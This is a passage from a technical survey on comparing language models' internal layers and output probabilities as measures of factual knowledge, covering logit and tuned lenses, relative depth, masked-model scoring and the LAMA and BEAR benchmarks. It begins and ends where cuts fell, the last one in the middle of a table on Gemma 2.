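Here $\mathrm{top}_k$ is the highest-ranked token at layer $k$, so $s$ is the first layer from which the top token stays the same through the final layer.

| Measure | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Nothing | The scale of the logits and competition from every other token |
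| Rank in the vocabulary | The scale | The size of the vocabulary and any preference of the lens for common tokens |
| Logit difference over a shared answer set | Competition from outside the set, and any bias that raises all candidates equally | The scale, and biases between candidates |
| KL divergence to the final output | The need to choose an answer | How spread out the final output is, and the model's mistakes |
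| Settling layer | The scale, and everything below first place | Close contests for first place, and the number of layers |

Logit scale affects comparisons of probabilities between models. Suppose a lens on model A gives "Kampala", "Nairobi" and "Kigali" logits of 2, 1 and 0, and a lens on model B gives them 4, 2 and 0. Ignoring all other tokens, "Kampala" has a probability of 0.67 in A and 0.87 in B. With a threshold of 0.8, the answer counts as having appeared in B but not in A, although it ranks first in both. The logit difference between "Kampala" and the runner-up, "Nairobi", is 1 in A and 2 in B, so it also depends on scale unless one uses only its sign, which shows whether the answer scores higher than the other candidates.

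*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports that restricted measure alongside ordinary top-token accuracy, and the results for one model show why both are useful. On the longest stories, the right relation was Phi-4-Reasoning's top token up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the last layer. The top token at the last layer was often a blank made of underscores, perhaps because the model's later training used a different prompt format. For those prompts, the settling layer would be the layer where the model settled on the blank. Restricting the comparison to relation words excludes the blank.

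The choice of measure can also change which model comes first. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the layer at which twelve Qwen2.5 models and their variants stop building new features and start refining a prediction. They located it in three ways:

- the layer where the updates switch, on average, from cancelling what is in the residual stream to reinforcing it
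- the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence to the final output falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3

The results below are for sentence-completion questions from the HellaSwag benchmark, as relative depths.

| Model | Updates start to reinforce | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
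| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The larger model makes the transition slightly earlier when measured by its updates, but clearly later when measured by the lens. The KL measure also failed in one case. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, it put the transition at layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 24 on competition mathematics, but at layer 1 on school mathematics. An unusually high divergence in the first layer could explain this, because it would raise the maximum that defines the halfway point. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their lens measures are somewhat unstable.

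### Is relative depth a fair unit?

Suppose A has 12 layers and B has 48, like the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Settling layer | 9 of 12 | 40 of 48 |
| Relative depth | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Layers left | 3 | 8 |

Model A is earlier by relative depth but has fewer layers left. Relative depth is the natural unit for measuring what share of its layers a model used, but the number of remaining layers matters more for how many further steps could revise the answer. Those steps may not be equally large in both models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less than those in the first, except for the last few.

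The gap between 0.75 and 0.83 is also less precise than it looks, because it amounts to one layer of the smaller model. If A had settled at layer 10 instead of layer 9, its relative depth would have been 0.83 too. Numbering the layers from zero gives 8/12 and 39/48, or 0.67 and 0.81, which nearly doubles the gap.

There is good evidence that layers in similar models correspond roughly by relative depth. Csordás and colleagues fitted a linear map from every layer of a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model to every layer of a 48-layer one. The maps predicted best between layers at the same relative depth. This comparison requires the models to share a tokenizer, so that their hidden states correspond to the same token positions.

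In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) extended the comparison to 24 models from several companies. At each layer, they recorded the state at the last token of 2,048 web texts and found each text's ten nearest neighbours. Two layers count as similar if the texts have the same neighbours in both, so the models can differ in width and vocabulary. For every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths were more similar on average than other pairs of layers.

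However, corresponding depths were only roughly proportional. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Mistral-7B has 32. Their early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller. Dividing by the number of layers can therefore separate layers that seem to correspond. Layer 15, for example, is at 19% of the depth in Llama-3.1-70B and 47% in Mistral-7B. In one of the paper's examples, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of a text's ten neighbours, at relative depths of 31% and 48%. This shows how loose the correspondence can be, although Wolfram and Schein don't present these as the best-matching layers.

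The pattern also depended on the input. It disappeared with random strings of characters, and early and late layers resembled one another whichever model they came from. The late layers of Gemma-2-9B differed considerably from those of its instruction-tuned version on prompts that tested instruction-following, although the two models have the same number of layers. Researchers comparing factual recall should therefore check whether the models' layers correspond on the prompts they use.

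### Is the lens equally faithful in both?

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* is a good test of this premise because its models, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, are all decoder-only and normalize in the same place. With the logit lens, family relations had high probability from about two-thirds of the depth in all of them, but the exact point was consistent within families and differed markedly between them, with Phi-4 earliest and the Qwen2.5 models latest. The study suggests that training pushes some models more than others to keep their intermediate states aligned with the unembedding. If that is the reason, Qwen2.5 may have worked out the relation as early as Phi-4 but stored it in coordinates that the lens can't decode. Part of the difference may still be in when the models work out the relation. In an experiment that swapped hidden states between runs,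 information about the first relation in a long story also seemed to finish reaching the last position later in Qwen2.5 than in Phi.

Further training of GPT-2 and Pythia can change the layer at which words become visible to the lens, even when the architecture stays the same. When the researchers trained all the weights on the family task, relation words became visible at much earlier layers, especially in larger models. When they trained only small additions to the attention blocks, the models also learned the task, but the words appeared at about the same depth as before. The models with all weights trained also used more of their layers to pass information between words, so the earlier reading doesn't mean that they finished the computation sooner.

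A fitted lens may reduce this problem, but its quality can also differ between models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which compares protein models of different sizes and training objectives, trained its tuned lenses for 250 steps on the narrowest models and up to 750 on the widest. It trained the lenses for masked and diffusion models on masked positions only. These adjustments are sensible, since wider models have larger maps to fit, but they don't guarantee equally good fits. Reporting each lens's error on new text, layer by layer, would show how close the fits are.

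One can also check a lens against behaviour that doesn't depend on it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens to find the layer at which all the valid options of a multiple-choice question had reached the top ranks. It then took a state from one layer while the model processed a sentiment question, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when the state was inserted at earlier layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted at later ones, and the switch came at about the depth the lens had indicated. Running a check like this in both models would make their readings much easier to compare.

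### Predicting human reading from 21 models

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) compared the layers of 21 models with data on how people read. The models came from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and had between 6 and 64 layers. At each layer, they used a lens to compute the probability $p$ of the next word and its surprisal, $-\log p$. Where a tokenizer split a word, they added the surprisals of the pieces, so each word had one score in every model. They used regression to predict a human measurement for each word, with and without surprisal, and recorded how much surprisal improved the fit.

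When researchers predict human data directly from hidden states, wider models give the regression more variables to fit because their states are longer. Using surprisal avoids this difficulty because it is always a single number.

Kuribayashi and colleagues used four kinds of human measurements: how long people looked at a word, how long they took to press a button for the next one, how long they took to choose between two continuations (the Maze task), and the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. They averaged the improvements across models within each fifth of relative depth. A 6-layer model has one layer in each of the first four fifths and two in the last, while a 64-layer model has 12 or 13 in each. Early layers usually predicted looking and button-press times best, and later layers usually did better on the Maze task and the N400.

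They used published tuned lenses, which existed for 14 of the models, and describe the results from the two lenses as generally consistent. The published averages mostly support this. In 10 of the 17 combinations of text and measurement, both lenses gave the best result in the same fifth, and in six the best fifths were adjacent. The exception was the N400 data from University College London (UCL), where the logit lens did best in the first fifth and the tuned lens in the last. The table gives the improvement in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000.

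| Data and lens | First fifth | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL N400, all words, logit lens | 57.45 | 33.30 | 14.01 | 12.89 | 32.26 |
| UCL N400, all words, tuned lens | 11.31 | 6.12 | 16.19 | 29.49 | 37.11 |
| UCL N400, last words only, logit lens | 3.77 | 1.96 | 2.64 | 8.07 | 16.31 |
| UCL N400, last words only, tuned lens | 1.34 | 2.60 | 6.30 | 9.52 | 13.26 |
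| Natural Stories button presses, last words only, logit lens | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Natural Stories button presses, last words only, tuned lens | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.53 |

When Kuribayashi and colleagues kept only the last word of each sentence or clause, both lenses gave their best results in the last fifth of the layers for the UCL data. But the best depth now differed between the lenses for button-press times on the Natural Stories texts, where it had been nearly the same before. The broad trend across many datasets is therefore more reliable than the best depth for any one of them.

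The lens may not be the only cause of the disagreements, because the logit-lens results include seven models that the tuned-lens results lack. The study's main regression, on 15,833 combinations of dataset, model and layer, doesn't settle this because it accounts for the lens's effect on overall prediction quality, but not for its effect on which depth is best. Comparing the two lenses on the same 14 models would test the lens's effect more directly.

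### Comparing layers without the vocabulary

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used the states from each layer of Pythia, Mamba, BERT and other models as numerical summaries of texts, without reading tokens from them through a lens. It tested these summaries on 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) also found a gain of at least 2% on a similar set of tasks with Pythia, Mamba and a third model.

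An intermediate layer can be soundly compared with the last layer of the same model because the width and tokenizer are the same. Comparing different models is harder. Both papers plot their layer measures against the percentage of depth and describe this as allowing a "fair comparison". This assumes that layers at the same percentage of depth correspond across models, which Wolfram and Schein found to be only approximately true.

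Skean and colleagues also measured how varied the states within a text are. They collect the states of its $N$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and compute

$$S = -\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i, \qquad \hat\lambda_i = \frac{\lambda_i(ZZ^\top)}{\mathrm{tr}(ZZ^\top)}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. If all the states are identical, $S$ is zero. If they are equally long and at right angles to one another, it is $\log N$. The matrix $ZZ^\top$ has one row and column per token, so models of different widths give matrices of the same size, and rotating the states changes nothing. The tokenizer still matters, since a text with 20 tokens in one model and 25 in another has a maximum of 3.00 in the first and 3.22 in the second.

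This entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, stayed high in BERT and changed little with depth in Mamba. Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to training on next-token prediction, and an image model trained to predict the next patch showed the same dip. This explanation fits Pythia's middle layers better than it fits BERT, which isn't trained to predict the next token but also did best at a layer before its last.

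These results suggest that the last layer is a poor default for summarizing a text, whatever the model's design, but they don't show where a particular fact appears. A layer can separate kinds of question before the answers are readable, as in Shinde's Mamba-2 experiment, and high entropy only means that the states differ from one another.

### Controls for a comparison of two models

A study that claims one model forms an answer earlier than another should report the following.

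- How many of the prompts each model answers correctly, with the main result on those that both do. Otherwise the settling layer of one model may describe a wrong answer.
- The number of tokens each answer has in each vocabulary, and a separate result for answers with one token in both.
- At least one measure that doesn't depend on scale, and both the first layer at which the answer ranks top and the layer from which it stays there. As Kongmanee found, the gap between them changes with the prompt.
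- The settling layer, the total number of layers, whether the count starts at zero or one, and the number of layers left, along with relative depth.
- The same comparison with a second lens on the same models, and the fit of any trained lens at each layer.
- A baseline from unrelated prompts. If "Kampala" reaches the top ten at layer 7 when the question is about Peru, its appearance there for Uganda says little.
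- The spread over prompts, since a difference of one layer may lie well within it. A failure to find a difference isn't evidence that two models are alike. The opposite conclusion, that they are unrelated, needs its own test too. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which compares models of 28 to 48 layers by relative depth, tests whether the correlation between their depth profiles is small enough to count as negligible, with a limit of 0.3 set for the purpose.

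## Final-layer probabilities as a common measure of knowledge

Comparing two models' final predictions requires fewer assumptions about tokenizers, depth and lenses than comparing them layer by layer, because every design covered so far ends by scoring tokens. Researchers can measure the probability of "Kampala" in GPT-2, T5, Huginn, or a commercial model whose weights they have never seen. Output probabilities also solve one problem from the previous section, where model A had a single token for "Kampala" and model B split the name in two. Multiplying the probabilities of B's two tokens gives a score for the whole name that can be compared with A's.

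Experiments that alter an internal state also use output probabilities to measure the effect. These probabilities can favour a wrong answer even when a probe of the hidden states would pick the right one.

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights and hidden states private, but some return log-probabilities, the logarithms of token probabilities. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) describes a tool for comparing model outputs and lists the models that returned log-probabilities in April 2026. These were OpenAI's models, Google's Gemini models from version 2.0 onward, and some models that Hugging Face offers through other companies' servers. The tool also connects to Anthropic's models, but they aren't on the list.

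The data cover the text a model has just generated and the most probable alternatives at each position. If a model wrote "Kampala", they show the probability it assigned to that word. The data may not be enough to score a sentence the researcher chooses, because a candidate such as "Thimphu" may not be among the alternatives. The studies below therefore use models with public weights.

### Scores for a single answer

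The simplest output score is the rank of the right token at a mask. LAMA, which Petroni and colleagues released in 2019 and BERTnesia later used, builds its statements from a template for each relation, such as "The capital of [X] is [Y]". For subject $s$, template $t$, correct object $o$ and vocabulary $V$, the model succeeds at $k$ if

$$\left|\{v \in V : P(v \mid s,t) > P(o \mid s,t)\}\right| < k$$

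so that fewer than $k$ tokens score higher than the right one. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, give the usual summary, called precision at $k$. It is the share of successes within each relation, averaged over relations, so a relation with many facts counts no more than one with few.

For an answer with several tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ after a prompt $q$, a decoder-only model gives the probability of the whole answer as a product:

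$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Each extra token can only lower the product, so some researchers take the average log-probability per token instead. Converted back into a probability, this average is the $n$th root of the product, $\sqrt[n]{P(a \mid q)}$.

This length-normalized score can reverse a ranking. Models A and B both assign "Nairobi" a probability of 0.25 and "Kampala" 0.15. In model A both names are single tokens, so normalization changes neither score. Model B splits "Kampala" into two tokens, so normalization raises its score to the square root of 0.15, about 0.39, which puts it ahead of "Nairobi". The two rankings now differ only because the models use different tokenizers.

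Another approach is to ask the model to verify an answer. The prompt contains the question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is

$$P_{\mathrm{True}}(a) = P(\text{"True"} \mid q, a, \text{the request to verify})$$

Researchers may divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". The length of the answer no longer matters directly, because the scored token is always the same. But the score now depends on how well the model handles true-or-false requests and on any general tendency to say "True". A small model that wasn't trained to follow instructions might complete the Uganda sentence correctly and still give "Kampala" and "Thimphu" nearly the same score.

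### Scoring a sentence with a masked model

A decoder-only model can score a whole sentence by multiplying the probability of each token given those before it. BERT has no such procedure, because it predicts a masked token from the words on both sides. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) studies a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). One masks each token of a sentence $S$ in turn, takes the log-probability of the missing token given all the others, and adds up the results:

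$$\mathrm{PLL}(S) = \sum_{t} \log P(s_t \mid S_{\setminus t})$$

The method overrates words that the tokenizer splits. BERT's tokenizer divides "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". "The traveler lost the souvenir" is not an especially predictable sentence, but each piece of the last word is easy to guess when the other two are visible. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, correct this by masking the target piece together with all later pieces of the same word. For a sentence made of words $w$, each with pieces $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the corrected score is

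$$\mathrm{PLL}_{\mathrm{l2r}}(S) = \sum_{w}\sum_{t} \log P\left(w_t \mid S_{\setminus \{w_{t'} :\, t' \ge t\}}\right)$$

BERT now has to predict "so" without seeing "uven" or "ir", and "uven" without seeing "ir". Everything outside the word stays visible.

They tested the correction on 782 pairs of short sentences in which BERT's tokenizer splits about a fifth of the words. Longer sentences should be less probable on average, but the original score tended to rate them as more probable. The corrected score fixed this, gave common words higher scores than rare ones more reliably, and agreed much better with GPT-2's sentence scores. A stricter version that masks all the pieces of a word at once did slightly worse because it penalizes split words too heavily. On BLiMP, which pairs grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the correction raised the accuracy of four masked models by between 0.2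 and 1.3 percentage points. The correction therefore matters most for sentences with many split words.

### From LAMA to BEAR

LAMA's rule that answers must be single tokens removes different facts for different models. RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, splits 88% of the names of United Nations member countries into multiple tokens. On LAMA's relation for capital cities, the rule removes 90% of the facts for the smaller RoBERTa and 46% for its multilingual relative XLM-RoBERTa. Comparing several models therefore requires dropping every answer that any of them splits. The answers in some relations are also very unevenly distributed. "Antarctica" is correct for 72% of the places in LAMA's continent relation, so a model can score well by always guessing it.

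Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (*BEAR*, 2024) replaced filling a gap with choosing among complete sentences. They insert each candidate answer into the template, score the resulting sentences, and count the fact as known if the correct one scores highest. They score sentences by log-likelihood for decoder-only models, which they call causal, and by pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) with Kauf and Ivanova's correction for masked models.

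The facts come from the knowledge base Wikidata. Wiland and colleagues removed relations that change often or have incomplete records, and subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" for a question about its maker. They also favoured well-known subjects to avoid disadvantaging models trained without Wikipedia. The dataset has 7,731 items in 60 relations, with three templates per relation. In 46 relations, several subjects share an answer, and the model chooses among 5 to 25 options. In the other 14, such as capitals, each subject has its own answer and there are up to 60 options. Each answer is correct equally often within its relation, so a model that always gives the same answer scores no better than chance.

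The paper's worked example uses four candidates for the capital of Uganda. The first column of numbers below gives the paper's log-likelihoods, and the next gives their shares after a softmax. The token counts are assumed for illustration, and the last column divides each log-likelihood by its token count.

| Sentence ends with | Log-likelihood | Share | Tokens in sentence | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
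| Kampala | −6.2 | 0.65 | 8 | −0.78 |
| Bandar Seri Begawan | −7.1 | 0.26 | 12 | −0.59 |
| Thimphu | −8.4 | 0.07 | 9 | −0.93 |
| Buenos Aires | −9.8 | 0.02 | 8 | −1.23 |

The sum ranks "Kampala" first, so the model passes. The average would rank "Bandar Seri Begawan" first, because the later pieces of a long name are easy to predict and raise its average. In Wiland and colleagues' tests, averaging tended to lower accuracy for this reason, and they recommend the sum.

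### Results for 22 models

Wiland and colleagues tested 6 masked and 16 causal models. Larger models did better within every family, and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (weights) scored highest, at 66.9%. The largest masked model had only 561 million parameters, so the two types can be compared only at small sizes.

| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| roberta-large | Masked | 355 | 21.5% |
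| bert-large | Masked | 335 | 19.9% |
| opt-350m | Causal | 350 | 19.6% |
| gpt2-medium | Causal | 355 | 19.0% |
| bert-base | Masked | 109 | 18.4% |
| roberta-base | Masked | 125 | 16.4% |
| opt-125m | Causal | 125 | 16.4% |
| gpt2 | Causal | 137 | 13.5% |
| Random choice | | | 4.7% |

They see a slight advantage for masked models and suggest that training with context on both sides may capture facts more effectively. The size of the advantage depends on the models compared. The smaller BERT beats the smallest GPT-2 by 4.9 points, but the larger BERT beats opt-350m by only 0.3, and the smaller RoBERTa ties with opt-125m. The multilingual XLM-RoBERTa models, left out of the table, score 14.3% and 11.4%, below smaller causal models. The standard errors for the models in the table are 0.4 to 0.8 points, but they measure variation across the three templates, not across training runs of the same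 model.

### Wording and the choice of tokens to count

For the relation between a capital and its country, the smaller BERT was right 63% of the time with "[X] is the capital of [Y]" and 65% with "[X] serves as the capital of [Y]", but only 20% with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". Far too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain the drop, and the Llama 2 models didn't show one. Wiland and colleagues suspect that BERT's training data, mainly Wikipedia, contains too few styles of writing.

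Averaging over three wordings also hides how often their results differ. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as known only if the right answer ranked first with all three. By that standard, gpt2-medium gets 10.1% of BEAR right, compared with an average of 19.0% across the wordings.

LAMA scores also depend on wording, so Adolphs and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on what a model knows. Adding ten completed examples of the same relation, chosen for their similarity to the question, raised the larger BERT's score from 32.5% to 44.8% on the T-REx part of LAMA. The biggest gain was on religious affiliation, where "Islamic" fits the template but LAMA's expected answer is "Islam". The examples show which form to use without adding any facts. Some of the other gains may be less meaningful. BERT originally completed "Rodmarton is a" with "farmer".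 After the example "Nantmor is a village", it assigned "village" a probability of 75.5%, but the example already contained that word.

Scoring only the answer's tokens instead of the whole sentence saves computation, but Wiland and colleagues found that it lowers accuracy significantly. For causal models, word order may be part of the reason. In "Uganda has its governmental seat in Kampala", with the country as the answer, a causal model scores "Uganda" before it reaches "Kampala", so the answer's score is the same whichever capital the question is about. The connection between the two names affects only the score for "Kampala".

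Kauf and Ivanova's correction made little difference on BEAR, even though it matters in sentences with many split words. Wiland and colleagues found a significant gain over the original PLL when they averaged scores, but not when they summed them.

### Later results with BEAR

BEAR has since become a standard tool, and *LM-PUB-QUIZ* (2024) provides software and a public leaderboard for it. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) repeated the test on 21 causal and 8 masked models with five templates per relation. The ranking at small sizes stayed the same, with roberta-large at 21.1%, bert-large at 19.3% and gpt2-medium at 18.4%. The large version of ModernBERT, a newer masked model, reached 22.0%, only slightly more than roberta-large.

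Newer causal models did not always do better on BEAR than older ones. The instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters scored 51.0%, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 12 billion scored 53.9%, while the older Gemma with 7 billion scored 62.4%. BEAR scores therefore don't track general progress in language models very closely, perhaps because later training teaches a model to answer requests, while BEAR uses plain statements.

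Kissling and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They turned the scores for the candidate answers into shares, as in the Uganda table, and took the largest share as the model's confidence. They then averaged the gap between confidence and the actual success rate. Masked models were much more overconfident than autoregressive ones. The smaller RoBERTa and opt-125m were both right about 16% of the time, but RoBERTa's calibration error was 0.48 and opt-125m's was 0.30. Averaging confidence over five wordings reduced the error for nearly every model, in one case from 0.15 to 0.02.

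They also compared ways of combining token scores, and again preferred summing over the whole sentence. Averaging gave better calibration but clearly lower accuracy. It also compresses the differences between candidates, so opt-1.3b's confidence never went above 0.5. Low confidence looks well calibrated when a model is usually wrong, but would make a model that is usually right underconfident.

### The effect of training data

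In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models from scratch on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested them with BEAR. The models used the GPT-2 and Llama architectures and two that aren't transformers, xLSTM and Mamba-2. Their GPT-2 with 355 million parameters scored 30.4%, while OpenAI's gpt2-medium, which is the same size, scored 19.0% in the original BEAR study. Comparisons between papers need some care, but this 11-point gap is more than four times the gap between roberta-large and gpt2-medium.

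They also counted how many sentences in the training text mention both the subject and the object of each fact. Their larger GPT-2 was correct on 87.5% of the facts with at least 1,024 such sentences and on 28.6% of the rest. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar dependence in OLMo, a causal model, with a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall.

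To compare designs fairly, Christoph and colleagues fitted a curve for the probability that a model answers correctly about a fact that occurs $x$ times:

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

$L_0$ and $x_0$ are the same for all models, and $\alpha$ measures how much each model gains from repetition. The fit gave $L_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = 0.88$, with $\alpha = 0.098$ for the larger GPT-2 and 0.120 for a Llama of similar size. At 1,000 occurrences, the curve predicts 55% for GPT-2 and 62% for Llama. Both models were trained on the same data, so this difference is better evidence about the effect of design than a comparison of published models would be, though it comes from only one training run of each model.

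### Scores that use both sides

A PLL is not the logarithm of a sentence's probability. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) notes that a sentence's probability can't be broken down into masked-token probabilities. Suppose a language has only two sentences, "Buenos Aires" and "Addis Ababa", and each occurs half the time. A perfect masked model predicts either word of a name with certainty from the other. Each sentence then has a PLL of zero, which corresponds to a probability of one, so the two "probabilities" add up to two. Kauf and Ivanova's correction doesn't help, because it hides only pieces of the same word. In BEAR, "Bandar Seri Begawan" therefore keeps some unfair advantage over "Kampala" when a masked model does the scoring.

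A PLL also counts the link between subject and answer twice, because BERT predicts "Kampala" with "Uganda" visible and "Uganda" with "Kampala" visible. Suppose a text mentions Uganda and Bhutan equally often. It pairs Uganda with Kampala 80% of the time and with Thimphu 20% of the time, and these percentages are reversed for Bhutan. A causal model that has learned this gives "Kampala" a share of 0.80 for Uganda. For a masked model that has learned the same pairings, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 for "Kampala" and 0.2 × 0.2 for "Thimphu", which gives "Kampala" a share of 0.94. Kissling and colleagues think masked models are overconfident because they have no well-defined sentence probability, and double counting could be one way this overconfidence arises.

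The ranking can change too. Leaving the template's other words aside, and assuming that the model's predictions in both directions are consistent with each other, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log P(a \mid s) + \log P(s \mid a) = 2\log P(a \mid s) - \log P(a) + \log P(s)$$

$P(s)$ is the same for every candidate, but $-\log P(a)$ lowers the score of answers that are common overall. Suppose a model gives London a probability of 0.5 and Oslo 0.4 as a particular person's place of death, but gives London 0.3 and Oslo 0.1 across all people. A causal score ranks London first. The masked score ranks Oslo first, because 0.4²/0.1 is 1.6 for Oslo and 0.5²/0.3 is about 0.83 for London. In BEAR every answer is correct equally often, so a penalty on common answers should tend to help. BERT's predictions needn't be consistent in the way this assumes, but part of its score may reflect the formula rather than better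 knowledge.

### Choosing from a list instead of recalling

In LAMA, the right answer must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, whereas in BEAR it must only score higher than the other answers on a list. The list excludes irrelevant continuations, but it also lets a model pick Uganda's capital correctly without being able to name it unaided. A model that has learned that Thimphu belongs to Bhutan and Buenos Aires to Argentina can rule out both, and may pick "Kampala" even if it has learned little about Uganda's capital.

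Accuracy depends heavily on the length of the list of options. Kissling and colleagues gave gpt2-large five options for the relations where each subject has its own answer, and it was right 49% of the time. Wiland and colleagues had earlier found 20.1% with up to 60 options. Chance is 20% with five options and 1.7% with the full lists, so we can't tell from either figure alone how many of these facts the model could produce without a list.

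Guessing on BEAR can also do much better than chance. Wiland and colleagues tested BioGPT, which has GPT-2's architecture but learned only from biomedical titles and abstracts. As they expected, it scored low, but its 10.8% is still more than twice the chance level, compared with 19.0% for gpt2-medium. The curve from Christoph and colleagues predicts a similar 12% for facts whose subject and object never appear together in a sentence. Some correct answers probably come from clues such as a person's name, which suggests a nationality. Such clues can also lead to wrong answers. Llama 2 gave the Turkish wrestler Kazım Ayvaz a 60% chance of having died in Turkey, though he died in Sweden.

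Sindlinger and colleagues tested how much BEAR accuracy depends on training text about the facts. They trained a GPT-2 on Wikipedia, found which facts it had learned, and trained a second one without the sentences that mention both the subject and the object of those facts. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mention only one of the two. On the 3,221 facts with at least ten supporting sentences, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

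The small drop is the net result of larger losses and gains. The second model got 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the first had right wrong, so it must have gained about 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to weaker competition from wrong answers. For example, when "Warsaw" is largely removed from the training text, it is no longer a strong wrong answer for other countries, so "Prague" can become the top answer for the Czech Republic. The second model still got about 400 facts right without the sentences most likely to teach them. The researchers' search for names may have missed some mentions, but many of these answers probably rest on indirect evidence.

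### Do masked models know more facts?

Masked models score higher on BEAR, but this is weak evidence that their training objective is better for storing facts, because differences in training data are large enough to explain the gap. Wiland and colleagues note that BERT learned from Wikipedia and GPT-2 did not, and that BEAR probably still favours models that did. When Christoph and colleagues trained a GPT-2 on Wikipedia, it outscored every masked model in either study of published models. The PLL may also favour masked models for reasons unrelated to knowledge, by discounting common answers and overrating names with several words.

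The results do support the weaker conclusion that, at a few hundred million parameters, masked models choose the right answer from a list about as often as causal models do, but their confidence is much less reliable. A proper test of the objectives would train a masked and a causal model of the same size on the same text and fit Christoph and colleagues' curve to both. It would also score both models with the same discount for common answers, because otherwise a difference in $\alpha$ could come from the scoring formula.

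## What final-layer probabilities leave out

Suppose two 12-layer models assign the same probability to every token after every input. After "The capital of Uganda is", for example, both assign "Kampala" a probability of 0.8. One model, Early, writes the answer into its residual stream at layer 3, while the other, Late, does so only at layer 12.

One can build such a pair from a three-layer model of the GPT-2 type whose third layer supplies the answer. Early has nine extra layers after the third, and Late has nine extra layers between the second and the third. If all the weights and biases in the extra layers are zero, these layers add nothing to the residual stream, and both models end with the same final state. The logit lens ranks "Kampala" first from layer 3 onward in Early but only at layer 12 in Late. Output scores cannot tell the models apart:

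1. Early and Late assign the same probabilities on every input.
2. An output score depends only on those probabilities, however many prompts it uses.
3. Every output score is therefore the same for both models.
4. The answer enters the residual stream at different layers in the two models.
5. Therefore no rule that takes only output scores can give the right layer for both.

Separately trained models never match this closely, but one such pair is enough for the argument, because a general rule would have to work for it too. More prompts or more precise probabilities would not help. An informed guess is still possible. If most models in a family form such answers at about 60% of their depth, recognizing the family from a model's outputs would give a reasonable estimate, but someone must first have looked inside models of that family. Experiments that change an internal state and measure the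 effect on the output could also work, since Early and Late would respond differently.

Output scores may still measure how much a model knows, if not where it holds that knowledge, but they can miss facts that a probe could find. For example, a third model could match Early in every output and also hold a fact in a coordinate that no later layer uses. Whether the model "knows" that fact depends on the definition of knowledge.

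### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge relative to a scoring method. Take a question $q$, a set $A$ of correct answers (including different wordings) and a set $B$ of plausible wrong ones. For a score $S$, knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in B}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\right]$$

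$K$ is the average of this share over all wordings of the question. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score based on its internal states gives a higher average $K$ than every score based on its output probabilities, by more than chance would explain.

In their worked example, they ask Gemma 2 which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The columns give three output scores and a probe score.

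| Answer | Probability | Length-normalized probability | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
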